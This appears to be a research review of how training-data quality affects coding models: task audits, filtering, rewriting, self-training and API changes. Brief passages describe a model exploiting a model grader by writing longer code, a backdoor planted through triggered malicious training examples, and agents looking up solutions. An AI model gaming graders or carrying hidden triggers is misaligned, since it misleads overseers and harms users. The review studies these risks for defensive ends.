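Auditing added 2.4 and 2.7 points, while dropping the never-solved tasks brought no overall gain. Results from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than any run on the original tasks. The original tasks had already been through some quality checks, so the gain over unchecked tasks could be larger. It is unknown whether the gain would be as large for a bigger model or a longer training run.

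Extra tests made no clear difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but Liu and colleagues found a benefit when they trained a smaller model on 4,889 tasks known to have weak tests. With stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 training steps, while the model trained with the old tests reached at most 55.5% in 350 steps. Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of this difference may be chance. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues had extra tests for only 143 of their 512 tasks, and these tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample.

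The other experiment compared 7,500 tasks that the audit had accepted with 7,500 that it had rejected. The accepted tasks produced a better model throughout, but an unfiltered collection contains both kinds, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of filtering. *The Verification Horizon* reports that filtering improved results on two benchmarks and left those on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

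### What the remedies cost

Some developers now check tasks before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes separate checks for whether the text is clear and whether the tests are adequate. The model's developers discard tasks that fail their automatic checks, which takes little effort but also removes tasks that a sentence of explanation could have fixed.

Human review gives the most trustworthy verdicts, but it is slow. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend a total of 404 hours on 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes per task, even though automatic audits had shown them where to look. At that rate, reviewing the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would take about 17,700 hours. The model-based audit of SWE-Gym cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting part of the cost of running the models. At that price, auditing SWE-rebench V2 would cost about $42,000. The 2024 screening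 shows that even three human reviewers per task can miss a lot when they only read the tests.

Running a test against several correct solutions is a better check than running it against one reference solution, because it can expose a test that depends on an arbitrary choice. Dan and colleagues did this for tasks with revised text by asking a second engineer to solve them without seeing the original text or the reference solution. The check is weaker when the solutions are similar, and somebody still has to decide whether each one is correct. In one SWE-Gym task, for example, the issue described a fault with arrays but gave a plain number as an example of the cause, and the test used a plain number. The two models disagreed about whether a patch that fixed only arrays was correct.

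When an audit finds an unstated requirement, the simplest repair is to add it to the task text. On one SWE-Gym task, adding a sentence about the wording of an error message raised a model's passes from zero to seven in eight attempts. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met all the researchers' conditions, and a repair can reveal part of the solution by naming the function to change. Tasks with complete instructions also give a model little practice at noticing what a real user has left out, so developers would need other exercises to teach it when to ask.

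Broader tests catch more wrong solutions but may also reject more correct ones. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if every patch it rejected was clearly wrong. In one task, five of the seven passing patches were wrong. Only one of the five new tests was kept, and it caught one of the five wrong patches.

With a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a person or model to score, a grader can accept any sensible function name and reward qualities that tests miss, such as good design. *The Verification Horizon* warns that a stronger model may learn to exploit a model that grades its work, for example by writing longer code to get a higher score from a grader that reads the code without running it. *SWE-RM* (2025) uses a trained grader that scores patches without running them, which gives more detailed feedback than pass or fail but depends on the grader's judgement. Even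 leading models disagree about which patches are correct. Of the 1,854 passing patches from the SWE-Gym audit, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 38% wrong and GPT-6.1 Sol judged 59% wrong. Rubrics are therefore safer as an addition to tests than as a replacement, with people checking a sample of the cases where the rubric and the tests disagree.

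## Removing defective code from a training set

Before reinforcement learning on tests, a model learns mostly by imitating existing code. Developers often keep the code they train on private, so for *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) trained two models themselves to find out how much faulty examples matter. One model learned from a large public collection of Python functions, and the other from the same collection without any function that a static analysis tool flagged.

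### Two training sets that differ by 6%

The researchers started with about 24 million Python files from The Stack, a public collection of open-source code. They kept functions that came with a written description, because they wanted the models to learn to turn descriptions into code. They dropped tests, empty placeholders and long functions. Of the 5.5 million functions left, they used 4,413,130 for training, 551,641 for the final test and the rest to monitor training.

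They looked for defects with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns associated with known faults. They applied 686 rules, 582 of them related to security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 of the training functions (4.98%) and found invalid syntax in another 37,253.

Just over half of the problems in the flagged functions were bad practices, such as opening a text file without specifying its character encoding or sending a web request without a time limit. About a fifth concerned security, including SQL injection, and another fifth concerned maintainability.

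The 4.98% figure depends heavily on what counts as a defect. An earlier study flagged between 39% and 97% of the functions in three other datasets, but mostly for indentation and long lines. Improta and colleagues removed such problems by automatically reformatting all their code before they looked for defects.

Both models began as copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from code. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on all the training functions and the other on the 4,156,154 that remained after cleaning. They then gave both models the description and first line of each of the 551,641 test functions and asked for the complete function.

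### What the two models wrote

The table also shows the results for DeepSeek-Coder before the researchers fine-tuned it.

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that Semgrep flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with invalid syntax | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The first fine-tuned model wrote about 32,000 flagged functions and the second about 12,000. Cleaning had little effect on whether the code worked. The models' scores differed by one point on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. That is about two problems, and the difference isn't statistically significant. In the main test, each model exactly reproduced the original human-written function about 11% of the time.

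The difference in flagged code is far too large to come from the choice of test functions. Because both models received the same prompts, the researchers could use McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where exactly one model wrote flagged code. The published figures imply that only the first model's code was flagged for about 24,100 prompts, and only the second's for about 3,800. The ratio of these counts is the odds ratio of 6.37 that the researchers report. The first model's overall rate of flagged functions was only 2.7 times the second's, so the odds ratio does not mean a sixfold difference in defects.

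Cleaning also reduced some kinds of problem much more than others. Each count below is the total number of problems in a model's output multiplied by the share of that kind. One function can have several problems.

| Kind of problem | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on the cleaned set | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Good practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
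| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |

The main result therefore comes mostly from the milder problems. Security problems fell by less than half, although most of the rules were about security. The researchers don't explain the difference, but the insecure patterns may have come from DeepSeek-Coder's original training data, which they could not clean.

Many of the maintainability problems were names that looked like functions but had no parentheses after them. In Python, `self.is_ready()` runs a function, while `self.is_ready` only refers to it. The second form is correct if `is_ready` is a stored value, but the code that shows this may be outside the function that Semgrep examined. Two of the researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's findings by hand, with a colleague settling disagreements, and accepted 97.75% as real problems. They did not check how many defects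 Semgrep missed.

One prompt was for a function that creates a hashed column, a column of scrambled codes, from a vehicle's listing number. The first model used MD5, an old method that Semgrep flags as insecure, and the second used the stronger SHA-256. Both functions met the request. MD5 would be a serious weakness in a digital signature, but it may be harmless if the code only labels rows in a table of used cars. A pattern-matching tool can't detect how the hash will be used, so the number of flagged functions is only a rough measure of harm.

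### What the comparison isolates

The two fine-tuned models had the same starting point, settings and test prompts, but only one was trained on the 256,976 functions removed from the other's training set. The comparison shows that removing defects from ordinary open-source training code can reduce the same kinds of defect in a model's output.

The researchers trained each model only once. McNemar's test accounts for chance differences between prompts, but not for differences between training runs, which produce slightly different models even from identical data. This variation is unlikely to explain the drop from 5.85% to 2.16%, but it could explain much of the drop in invalid syntax from 7.13% to 6.68%. Even if the smaller drop is real, most of the invalid output must have another cause, because the model fine-tuned without any invalid examples still produced nearly as much of it.

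The researchers used Semgrep both to clean the training set and to grade the output, so the result shows only that the second model learned to avoid patterns Semgrep detects. The model may also have avoided similar faults that Semgrep has no rule for, or it may have replaced some detectable faults with ones Semgrep misses. Grading the output with a different tool would have helped show which.

Semgrep would probably flag the line in the first section's registration function that pastes the username into a database command, and the filter would then remove the whole function from the training set. If somebody had repaired that line first, the function could pass the filter even though it still stores every username in both a database and a spreadsheet file. No general rule forbids storing the same data in two places, since some teams have a good reason to do it.

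The study also covers only fine-tuning. DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on a vast amount of code, so the second model had still been exposed to bad examples. Its remaining defects may come from that earlier training, or they may be mistakes it didn't learn from examples. The first model, for instance, often wrote `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing, which people rarely do. Also cleaning the original corpus might have reduced defects further, but the experiment can't show by how much. The results may also differ for other programming languages and for the much larger models behind today's coding agents.

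### Sorting the evidence from 114 papers

He and colleagues looked for wider evidence in a systematic review of research on training data and generated code. They searched five databases for work published up to the end of 2025, followed citations to and from the papers they selected, and scored the candidates for relevance and rigour. This left 114 papers. They chose the pass mark only after a first round of scoring, so the selection involved some judgement.

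They then recorded each link that a paper made between a fault in training data and a fault in generated code, such as a link between insecure examples and insecure output. A paper could contribute more than one link. They found 101 links in 67 papers and grouped them into 12 families. In two families, models reproduce bad examples. One has 14 links between incorrect or outdated examples and incorrect output, and the other has 10 between vulnerable examples and insecure output. Many of the other links involve things that are missing or scarce in the training data, which filtering can't add.

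The number of links measures how often researchers have made a connection, but the strength of their evidence varies widely. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the training data and compared the resulting models. Some researchers added defects on purpose. In one experiment in the review, researchers planted malicious examples with a trigger in the training data of a model that writes hardware designs, and the model reproduced the malicious code when the trigger appeared. Improta and colleagues describe another experiment in which vulnerable output grew more than in proportion to the vulnerable examples. That experiment used fewer than 700 functions and simulated an attack, so it is better evidence that models can learn such faults than of how often they learn them from ordinary code.

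Other papers are observational. One audit of a public training corpus found 19,944 files containing a known vulnerability that a later version fixes. Models may therefore learn from code that has since been fixed, and using the newer versions seems an easy remedy. The audit doesn't show how often models repeat those vulnerabilities. Another study found that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than their fixed versions. Training data is a likely reason, but not the only possible one.

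Some reported links between training data and the quality of generated code are only proposed explanations. One paper found signs of poor structure in generated code and suggested that unfiltered public code was the cause. Another found that generated programs ran more slowly than reference solutions and suggested that training data contains few efficient examples. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tested its explanation by training a model on better code. He and colleagues therefore didn't combine the results into one estimate, and they warn that papers reporting successful methods may be more likely to be published.

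### Removing code that doesn't compile

The simplest filter removes code with invalid syntax. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, tested this filter at an earlier stage of training than Improta and colleagues. They continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on about 50 billion tokens, 16% of them from code. They varied the code between runs and kept the other text, the settings and the total number of tokens the same.

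They first removed every Python sample that Python 3.10 couldn't compile. They then ran Pylint, a static analysis tool that scores code from 0 to 10 on errors and coding standards. They lowered the scores of samples with a high proportion of comments, then removed every sample that scored below 7. The table shows the results on HumanEval and on HumanEval+, which has the same problems but more tests.

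| Code in the training data | Samples available | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 million | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Without samples that don't compile | 37 million | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Also without samples scoring below 7 | 24 million | 39.5% | 33.2% |

Fujii and colleagues report that the syntax filter improved scores on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, and He and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for such filters. But at the end of training, one score was about a point higher with the filter and the other was slightly lower. Fujii and colleagues also tested the models at four earlier points, and averaged over all five tests, the filter added 1.7 points on HumanEval and 0.5 on HumanEval+. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 1.7 points is about three of them. The filter probably helped a little, but a single run with each dataset isn't enough to establish this.

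The check is still worth making because it takes little compute and seems to do little harm, but it misses many defects. Compiling a Python file checks its syntax, not whether the modules it imports exist. Code that imports `urllib2`, which is missing from Python 3, passes the filter and fails only when somebody runs it.

Pylint's scores cover much more than syntax. Together, the two filters raised the model's HumanEval score by 2.6 points and its HumanEval+ score by 1.8. The second filter removed a third of the remaining samples, but this barely reduced the amount of code the model trained on because there was more than each run could use. A developer with less code would have to repeat the remaining samples or train for a shorter time, and might do better with a lower threshold.

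The two studies found different benefits from filtering. Improta and colleagues found fewer static analysis warnings and no clear change in correctness. Fujii and colleagues found slightly better correctness, but they didn't report Pylint scores for the model's own code.

### A small set of real security fixes

Security fixes provide pairs of examples, one version of the code with a vulnerability and one without. However, programmers often combine a fix with other work, such as renaming variables or adding a feature. A model trained on the whole change could learn to associate the new names with secure code.

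*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) selected fixes by hand from three existing datasets and excluded changes unrelated to the fixes. The final set had only about 1,600 programs. In one pair of programs, the defective version displays text from users on a web page without checking it, so a user could insert a script that runs in other people's browsers. The only change in the fixed version is a call to a function that makes the text harmless.

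The researchers trained two short sequences of numbers, called prefixes, that steer the model towards secure or insecure code, rather than retraining the whole model. Each prefix is about a thousandth of the model's size. For the lines that the fix had changed, they trained the prefixes to separate the secure version from the insecure one. For the unchanged lines, they kept the model's predictions close to the original ones so that it could still write working code. On tests designed to elicit vulnerabilities, the secure prefix raised one 2.7-billion-parameter model's share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%. The model's correctness scores stayed about the same.

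The researchers also trained prefixes on a set about 19 times as large, drawn from the same three datasets without careful selection. The smaller set gave better results on both security and correctness, according to He and colleagues. For this purpose, a clear difference between the good and bad versions mattered more than the number of examples.

This supports careful selection, but it isn't evidence for deleting all insecure code. He and Vechev needed the insecure versions because they trained the prefixes on the contrast between insecure and fixed code. A bad example does harm when training rewards the model for imitating it, but it can teach the model what to avoid if it is labeled and paired with a repaired version. A developer who finds a vulnerable file might therefore remove it from the general corpus but keep it for this kind of training.

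Selecting code by hand is also slow. In one study in the review, people took about 108 hours to examine 333 samples of generated code. At that rate, checking the 4.4 million functions in Improta and colleagues' training set would take about 1.4 million hours. People can curate a small set for a serious kind of fault, but a general corpus needs automatic filters.

### Filtering the examples or checking the output

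Static analysis can find the same faults in a finished change that it can find in a training set. A coding agent could run Semgrep on its own code and repair what it finds, so a team might reasonably question whether to retrain the model.

Filtering leaves less code to repair. At the rates in Improta and colleagues' test, a change with 50 new functions would contain about three flagged functions if the model was trained on unfiltered code, and about one if it was trained on filtered code. Each repair takes time and can go wrong. In a study described by He and colleagues, feedback from analysis tools helped a model repair part of its faulty code, but most of the improvement came in the first two rounds and some repairs introduced new problems.

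Neither method removes the need for the other. The second model still wrote about 12,000 flagged functions, so its users would need to check the output. Static analysis also misses some of the faults it is supposed to detect. One security checker in the review, with 189 rules, found 79% of the insecure patterns that its rules covered. A team that uses the same rules on the training data and the output will miss the same kinds of faults in both.

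Most teams that use coding agents can't change the underlying model's training. But teams that fine-tune a model on their own code can still apply the result by running their usual checks on that code first. They should then compare the new model with one trained on the unfiltered code, because filtering sometimes makes results worse. He et al. cite a filter for Java tests that improved most results but, with one model, reduced the share of generated tests that compiled.

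An agent can also copy bad code from the repository it is working on, even if its training set was clean. In a messy codebase, repairing the code that agents are most likely to read may help sooner than retraining.

### Defects that belong to a whole program

Of the 101 links in the review, 61 concern correctness. Only six concern robustness (how well code handles bad input and other problems), maintainability or understandability, although the last two largely determine how hard a large change is to review and build on.

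The count slightly understates what researchers know because it includes the work of Improta and colleagues only under correctness, for the small drop in invalid syntax. They found larger effects on maintainability in a direct comparison, but these involve small problems within a single function, such as missing parentheses or two identical branches. They also excluded functions longer than 450 Python tokens or 800 characters, so their results don't cover anything like the 240-line function that an agent built up in SlopCodeBench.

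The evidence on understandability is also limited to small pieces of code. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on pairs of original and simplified Python programs, then asked four people to rate 50 of its outputs for clarity. These ratings are closer to what a reviewer cares about than a count of warnings, but they don't show whether someone could follow a change across 40 files.

Many faults in large programs also can't be removed by deleting defective examples, because no individual piece of code is defective. Suppose a project has two functions that do the same job. Each may be correct, tidy and secure, so a filter that examines one function at a time will keep both. The filter would have to examine the whole project to detect the duplication, or to detect a change that puts code in the wrong part of a program or handles errors differently from the rest of the project.

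Filters tuned on short problems can make a model worse at long ones. In a study cited by He and colleagues, researchers removed long files from the training data. When training was limited, the model did better on benchmarks of short programs, so a developer who checked only HumanEval at that point would have kept the filter. But the model became worse at predicting the contents of long files, and further training erased the gain on short programs.

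## Rewriting a training corpus and filling its gaps

After applying their two filters, Fujii and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, repair the remaining Python samples by rewriting them twice. This improved their own model's scores far more than deleting code with the filters had. The resulting public dataset, SwallowCode, contains 16.1 billion tokens.

### Two rounds of rewriting

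In the first round, the larger model applied Google's style guide for Python. It gave variables and functions clearer names, split up functions that did several jobs, and added error handling, type hints and short descriptions.

A model trained on this version still repeatedly called functions or imported libraries that didn't exist, chose slow methods, and wrote trivial code, such as programs that only print a constant. The second round of rewriting addressed these faults. The larger model had to make each sample use efficient methods and work without code from other files, and it had to turn very simple samples into something "more educational and useful". When the researchers tried giving the larger model all the instructions at once, it followed some and neglected others.

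Suppose the web service has this function, which checks a list for repeated email addresses:

```python
from accounts.text import clean

def chk(l):
    r = []
    for a in l:
        for b in r:
            if clean(a) == clean(b):
                return True
        r.append(a)
    return False
```

After both rounds, it might look like this:

```python
def has_duplicate_email(emails: list[str]) -> bool:
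    """Return True if two addresses match, ignoring case."""
    seen: set[str] = set()
    for email in emails:
        normalized = email.strip().lower()
        if normalized in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(normalized)
    return False
```

The first round would supply the names, type hints and description. The second would replace the inner loop, which compares each address with all the earlier ones, and remove the import so that the function runs by itself.

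The table shows the scores of Llama 3.1 8B after training on each version. The setup was the same as in the filtering experiment, so only the code in the training data differed between runs. The last row is for Stack-Edu, an existing dataset of code that scored highly with classifiers trained on a model's ratings of educational value and structure.

| Code in the training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
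|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| After both filters | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| After the first rewrite | 48.6% | 41.1% |
| After the second rewrite (SwallowCode) | 54.0% | 48.1% |
| Stack-Edu | 37.0% | 32.0% |

Rewriting accounts for about 14.5 of the 17 points that the model gained on HumanEval when trained on SwallowCode instead of the original code. The researchers trained only one model on each version, but a gain of this size is unlikely to be chance. SwallowCode also beat Stack-Edu by about 10 points when they started from a different model, Qwen2 7B.

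Deleting the samples that the larger model scored lowest gave no better HumanEval result than the simple filters, although scoring took almost as much computing time as rewriting. Rewriting the original code without filtering it first gave a score of 46.5% after the first rewrite, only about two points lower than with filtering. Training on an equal mixture of filtered and rewritten code gave 41.2%, so most of the benefit of rewriting disappeared when only half the code was rewritten.

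The first round of rewriting took about 23,700 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips, 15 times as much as one of the training runs. That much computation is easier to justify for a public corpus than for a single model, because other developers can reuse the finished dataset.

### What else could explain the gain

The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from cleaner code. The rewriting model has almost nine times as many parameters as the model trained on its output, and it could have added its own programming knowledge to the samples, especially when it replaced a trivial one with something more useful. Comparing SwallowCode with code that the larger model wrote from scratch would help separate the effect of this added knowledge from that of cleaner code.

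Rewriting also made the training data more like HumanEval, a test that gives a model the first line and description of a short function to complete. The rewritten samples have descriptions and type hints, and they are self-contained. Fujii and colleagues searched SwallowCode for HumanEval problems and found no close matches, which makes copying unlikely but doesn't rule out an advantage from the similar format. They also used a newer test to check whether the larger model had passed on memorized benchmark content, but only for a mathematics dataset rewritten the same way.

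The first rewrite lowered scores by about 10 points on MBPP, another set of short problems. The tests call functions by unconventional names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, and the researchers found that the model tended to change these to the standard style, which made the tests fail, so they dropped MBPP from their evaluation. But the renaming is also a real fault, because other code in an existing project may already call the function by its unconventional name and will break if an agent changes it.

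The larger model's mistakes can enter the corpus too. In a sample of 100,000 rewritten snippets, 0.46% had invalid syntax after the second round. This is low, but code with valid syntax may still behave differently from the original, and the researchers considered it infeasible to find every such error in billions of tokens. In the email example, the larger model can't see what `clean` does and has to guess. If `clean` treats ada+news@example.com and ada@example.com as the same address and the rewritten code doesn't, the new function will miss duplicates that the old one caught.

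The rewritten example also no longer shows how to reuse code in a large project. The old function called the project's shared code for cleaning addresses, while the new one has its own version. A model trained on millions of self-contained samples may become more likely to duplicate code a project already has. HumanEval can't detect this, because its problems have no surrounding project.

Fujii and colleagues wanted to keep the variety of real programs, so they rewrote existing code instead of generating it from scratch. But one model following the same instructions for about 20 million samples will tend to make similar choices each time. They acknowledge that the dataset may reflect the model's preferences for certain names and solutions.

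### AI-written code in later corpora

Training corpora collected from public repositories will increasingly contain AI-written code, even when their developers don't choose to include it, as SwallowCode's did. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) ran a detector on changes to the top 1,000 GitHub repositories from 2022 to 2025 and found that AI-written code was already a substantial part of new code. It was most common in tests, documentation and routine code that connects other parts, while people still wrote most of the core logic. Nearly identical insecure code also appeared in unrelated projects, probably because their developers used the same models. This repetition could make a once-rare bad pattern common in the next corpus. These findings depend on how accurately the detector infers authorship from the code.

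Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested the effects of repeatedly training a model on its own output. In each round, the model wrote a pool of programs, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 selected from that pool. They compared no checks, fixed checks (such as whether the code compiled), and checks by the model itself.

The models ended up worse at programming problems than when they started, whichever check the researchers used. Fixed checks kept the code valid and sometimes slowed the decline. When a model judged its own programs, its acceptance scores rose while fewer of its programs were correct.

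A model's check on its own programs stops working when it accepts faulty programs as often as correct ones. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct, and the check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones. Then 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, of the accepted programs are correct. If the check accepts 95% of both kinds, only 60% of the accepted programs are correct, the same as with no check. A model's own judgement can drift towards this second case because each round of training changes how the model judges programs as well as how it writes them. A compiler applies the same standard in every round, although it accepts many faulty programs.

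*Chasing Shadows* (2025) also found a clear decline over ten generations of models, each trained on code from the one before. Both experiments are harsher than ordinary training, which adds new human code. Song and colleagues also used fairly small models, the main one having 1.1 billion parameters.

SwallowCode does not contradict these results, because a larger model reworked human code for a smaller one, so the smaller model could learn something new. The risk is greater when a corpus fills up with code that comes from models no better than the one in training and that nobody has checked carefully. Corpus builders have often been able to treat a merge as a sign that someone approved of the code, but that is less safe now. At the company that doubled its pull requests, about a third of them had no human review by April 2026. Recording who wrote and reviewed each change would let corpus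 builders give more weight to code that people had examined.

### When a library changes

Even perfect code becomes outdated when a library it uses changes its API (application programming interface). The API defines the names of the library's functions, what they accept and what they return. In *RustEvo^2*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep up with these changes in Rust, which has a new version about every six weeks. They collected 588 API changes from Rust's own libraries and 15 others, then used a model to write a programming task and tests for each change. Each task requires the changed function but doesn't name it.

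To study the effect of training dates, they gave five models 204 tasks based on code changes from 2023, which all the models could have seen in training, and 220 based on changes from late 2024 and January 2025, which none could have seen. The table shows the average share of each set that the models solved on the first attempt.

| Information about the API | Changes before the cutoff | Changes after the cutoff |
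|---|---|---|
| Not provided | 56.1% | 32.5% |
| Provided | 70.9% | 41.4% |

Missing knowledge may not explain all of the drop from 56.1% to 32.5%. If it did, giving the models the information should have removed most of the gap, but the gap grew to 29.5 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of information about functions they already know. The newer tasks may also be harder, and some failures may be working programs written in an older way, because the tests check whether a solution uses the intended function.

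Automatic search also raised the average score on recent changes, from 34.9% to 48.4% across five models, two of which were not in the first group. Liang and colleagues estimate that this closed about 60% of the gap to the score models get when they have the right information from the start. But their figures for that comparison match the models' scores on all 588 tasks, old and new, so the 60% is unreliable.

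The models are from early 2025 or before. Newer models' training data will cover these particular changes, but the same problem will arise with changes made after each model's cutoff.

Outdated code can come from three different gaps in a corpus, and He and colleagues recommend checking for each of them.

| Problem | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus has examples that no longer work | Code that imports `urllib2`, which Python 3 lacks | Remove or rewrite them, or label them with the version they need |
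| The corpus has few examples of the replacement | A newer, safer function that most programmers haven't adopted | Add examples, or use the existing ones more often in training |
| The change came after the training cutoff | A function added last month | Give the model current documentation while it works |

Removing old examples doesn't teach a model the replacement, and adding examples of last year's functions won't help with this month's. Labeling old examples is often better than deleting them all, which can do harm because agents still need the old functions when they work on projects that use old versions.

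Some gaps are also easier for an agent to notice than others. Code that imports `urllib2` fails as soon as the agent runs it under Python 3, and the agent can use the error message to look up the fix. A replacement that is rare in the corpus is harder to notice because the old method still works. Liang and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to get the first few elements of a list as a fixed-size array. Rust had added a safe function for this shortly before the model's cutoff, but the model used unsafe memory operations. It used the new function correctly once the researchers told it about the change. An agent that looks for documentation only after an error would not have found the function.

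Changes in behaviour, where a function keeps its name, inputs and type of result but does something different, are harder still. In tests by Liang and colleagues, ten models solved an average of 38.0% of such tasks even when given information about the API, compared with 65.8% for newly approved functions. The compiler usually can't catch the change because the old call is still valid. Agents should therefore check which version of each library a project uses and read the library's list of changes before upgrading, and the tests should cover the behaviour the project relies on.

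### The right mixture depends on the job

Adding examples of a rare function reduces the share of everything else in the training data. In one experiment in the review by He and colleagues, a model's results improved as the share of examples about a single API grew, then fell once that share passed about 80%. The best share will differ between tasks, so developers need to test a mixture on tasks like their users'.

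*Brevity is the soul of wit* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the study of long files mentioned in the previous section, is a good example. Singh, Yang and colleagues had a sensible reason for removing long files. In a large public collection of Python code, the longest 2% of files held 20% of the tokens, and many of the longest were nearly useless. One was a list of names and phone numbers, and another was a hangman game that repeated essentially the same `if` statement thousands of times.

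The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on this collection with and without its longest files. When they removed enough of these files to halve the number of tokens, the model needed half as much training to match the model trained on every file on short problems. With equal training, the model trained on the smaller set led by up to 3.5 points on HumanEval after 8,000 steps, but the lead had disappeared by 16,000. By then, that model had seen the remaining files about four times, and its predictions of unseen long files had become worse.

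A developer with little computing time who wants a model for short functions could reasonably use this filter. It is a poor choice for a coding agent, which often has to work with long files. Length is also only a rough sign of bad data. A filter that recognised lists of data and excessive repetition could remove the phone book and keep a long, well-organised program.

### What finished files leave out

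A finished file shows which design the programmers chose, but seldom why they chose it, what they tried first or what a reviewer objected to. People need this information to make large changes, and a model trained only on finished files has to infer it. The information is easily lost. In Bun's port to Rust, the final merge combined thousands of commits into one, so training data taken only from the merged version would include a million lines of Rust but none of the corrections that led to them.

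Some developers therefore train models on the records of software projects, usually in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses pull requests from GitHub, including sequences of commits, each with the programmer's message about the change. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) arranges its data more like an agent's work, with code searches, edits and test runs in order.

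*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data in more detail than most and reports the effect of some of its parts. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, trained two of the company's Nemotron models. About 41% of the training tokens came from merged pull requests, with linked issues and review discussions where available. Another 20% came from whole repositories. The researchers kept a repository only if enough of its files used one another, and they put connected files next to each other. They also used commit histories and build and test logs. Agents' work records, which list the commands an agent ran, its edits and the results, made up 10% of the tokens. The researchers removed records in which the agent had looked up the solution or kept rereading the same files.

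In one comparison, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with and without the agents' records, then gave each version the same fine-tuning. The table shows the share of tasks each version solved. SWE-bench Multilingual has tasks in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench has tasks for an agent working from a command line.

| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
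|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agents' records | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With agents' records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Pull requests, repositories and histories alone made little difference on the first two benchmarks, and the score on the third fell. Most of the gain appeared after the researchers added the agents' records. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance. They didn't train a version on agents' records alone, so the other data may have helped more when combined with those records than it did without them.

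A longer run with 500 billion tokens added 7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and between 3 and 4 points on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The model also handled long tasks better. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of attempts that failed because the agent ran out of context (the amount of text it can handle at once) fell from 4.1% to 0.6%. For a larger model, the clearest gain was on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks, where its score rose from 11.7% to 15.7%, but its scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro fell slightly.

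Commit histories did teach models one specific skill, which was reconstructing a file from its history of changes. In a short experiment, a model trained without such histories got 1.3% of the files exactly right, and one trained with many of them got 29.8%. An agent needs this skill to follow how code has changed, but the researchers found that measures like this one did not reliably predict how well a model would do after fine-tuning.

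#### Passed tests or maintainable code

Singhal and colleagues judge the models' software mainly by whether it passes tests. They don't measure whether the changes are easier to review, reuse more existing code or stay manageable as a program grows. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about two in five patches that passed the tests, so a gain of a few points on SWE-bench is weak evidence of more maintainable code. The researchers already have models that had different midtraining but the same fine-tuning, and could fairly easily run them on SlopCodeBench to see which models' code degrades faster.

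Their data is also a limited source of reasons. It includes only merged pull requests, so it will have earlier versions of some successful changes but few designs that maintainers rejected outright. Adding rejected pull requests would help only partly because, as Peralta and colleagues found, many show no reason for the rejection. Review comments may also become less useful, since many comments on agents' pull requests only tell an agent what to do next.

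*Learning to Commit* (2026) comes closer to measuring what maintainers want. It notes that they often reject working code because it feels "alien" to the project. It proposes that an agent learn from the project's own commit history, and it treats how well a change fits the project as a goal to evaluate in its own right. This could help with unwritten conventions, but an agent that learns from a messy history may also pick up bad practices.

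A better-organised commit history can help coding agents even without new training. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that several models repaired faults better when given both a history divided into runnable commits and the results of a search for the commit that introduced the fault. The paper recommends training agents to prepare changes for later review and maintenance, as well as to complete the task.

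It also warns that agents' full work records can hide useful information among repeated searches, abandoned attempts and mistaken explanations. An abandoned attempt is valuable if the record includes the reason it failed; otherwise, a model may learn to repeat it. The paper therefore suggests training tasks with both helpful and misleading histories, so researchers can see whether a model learns to check old explanations against the code and tests before relying on them.
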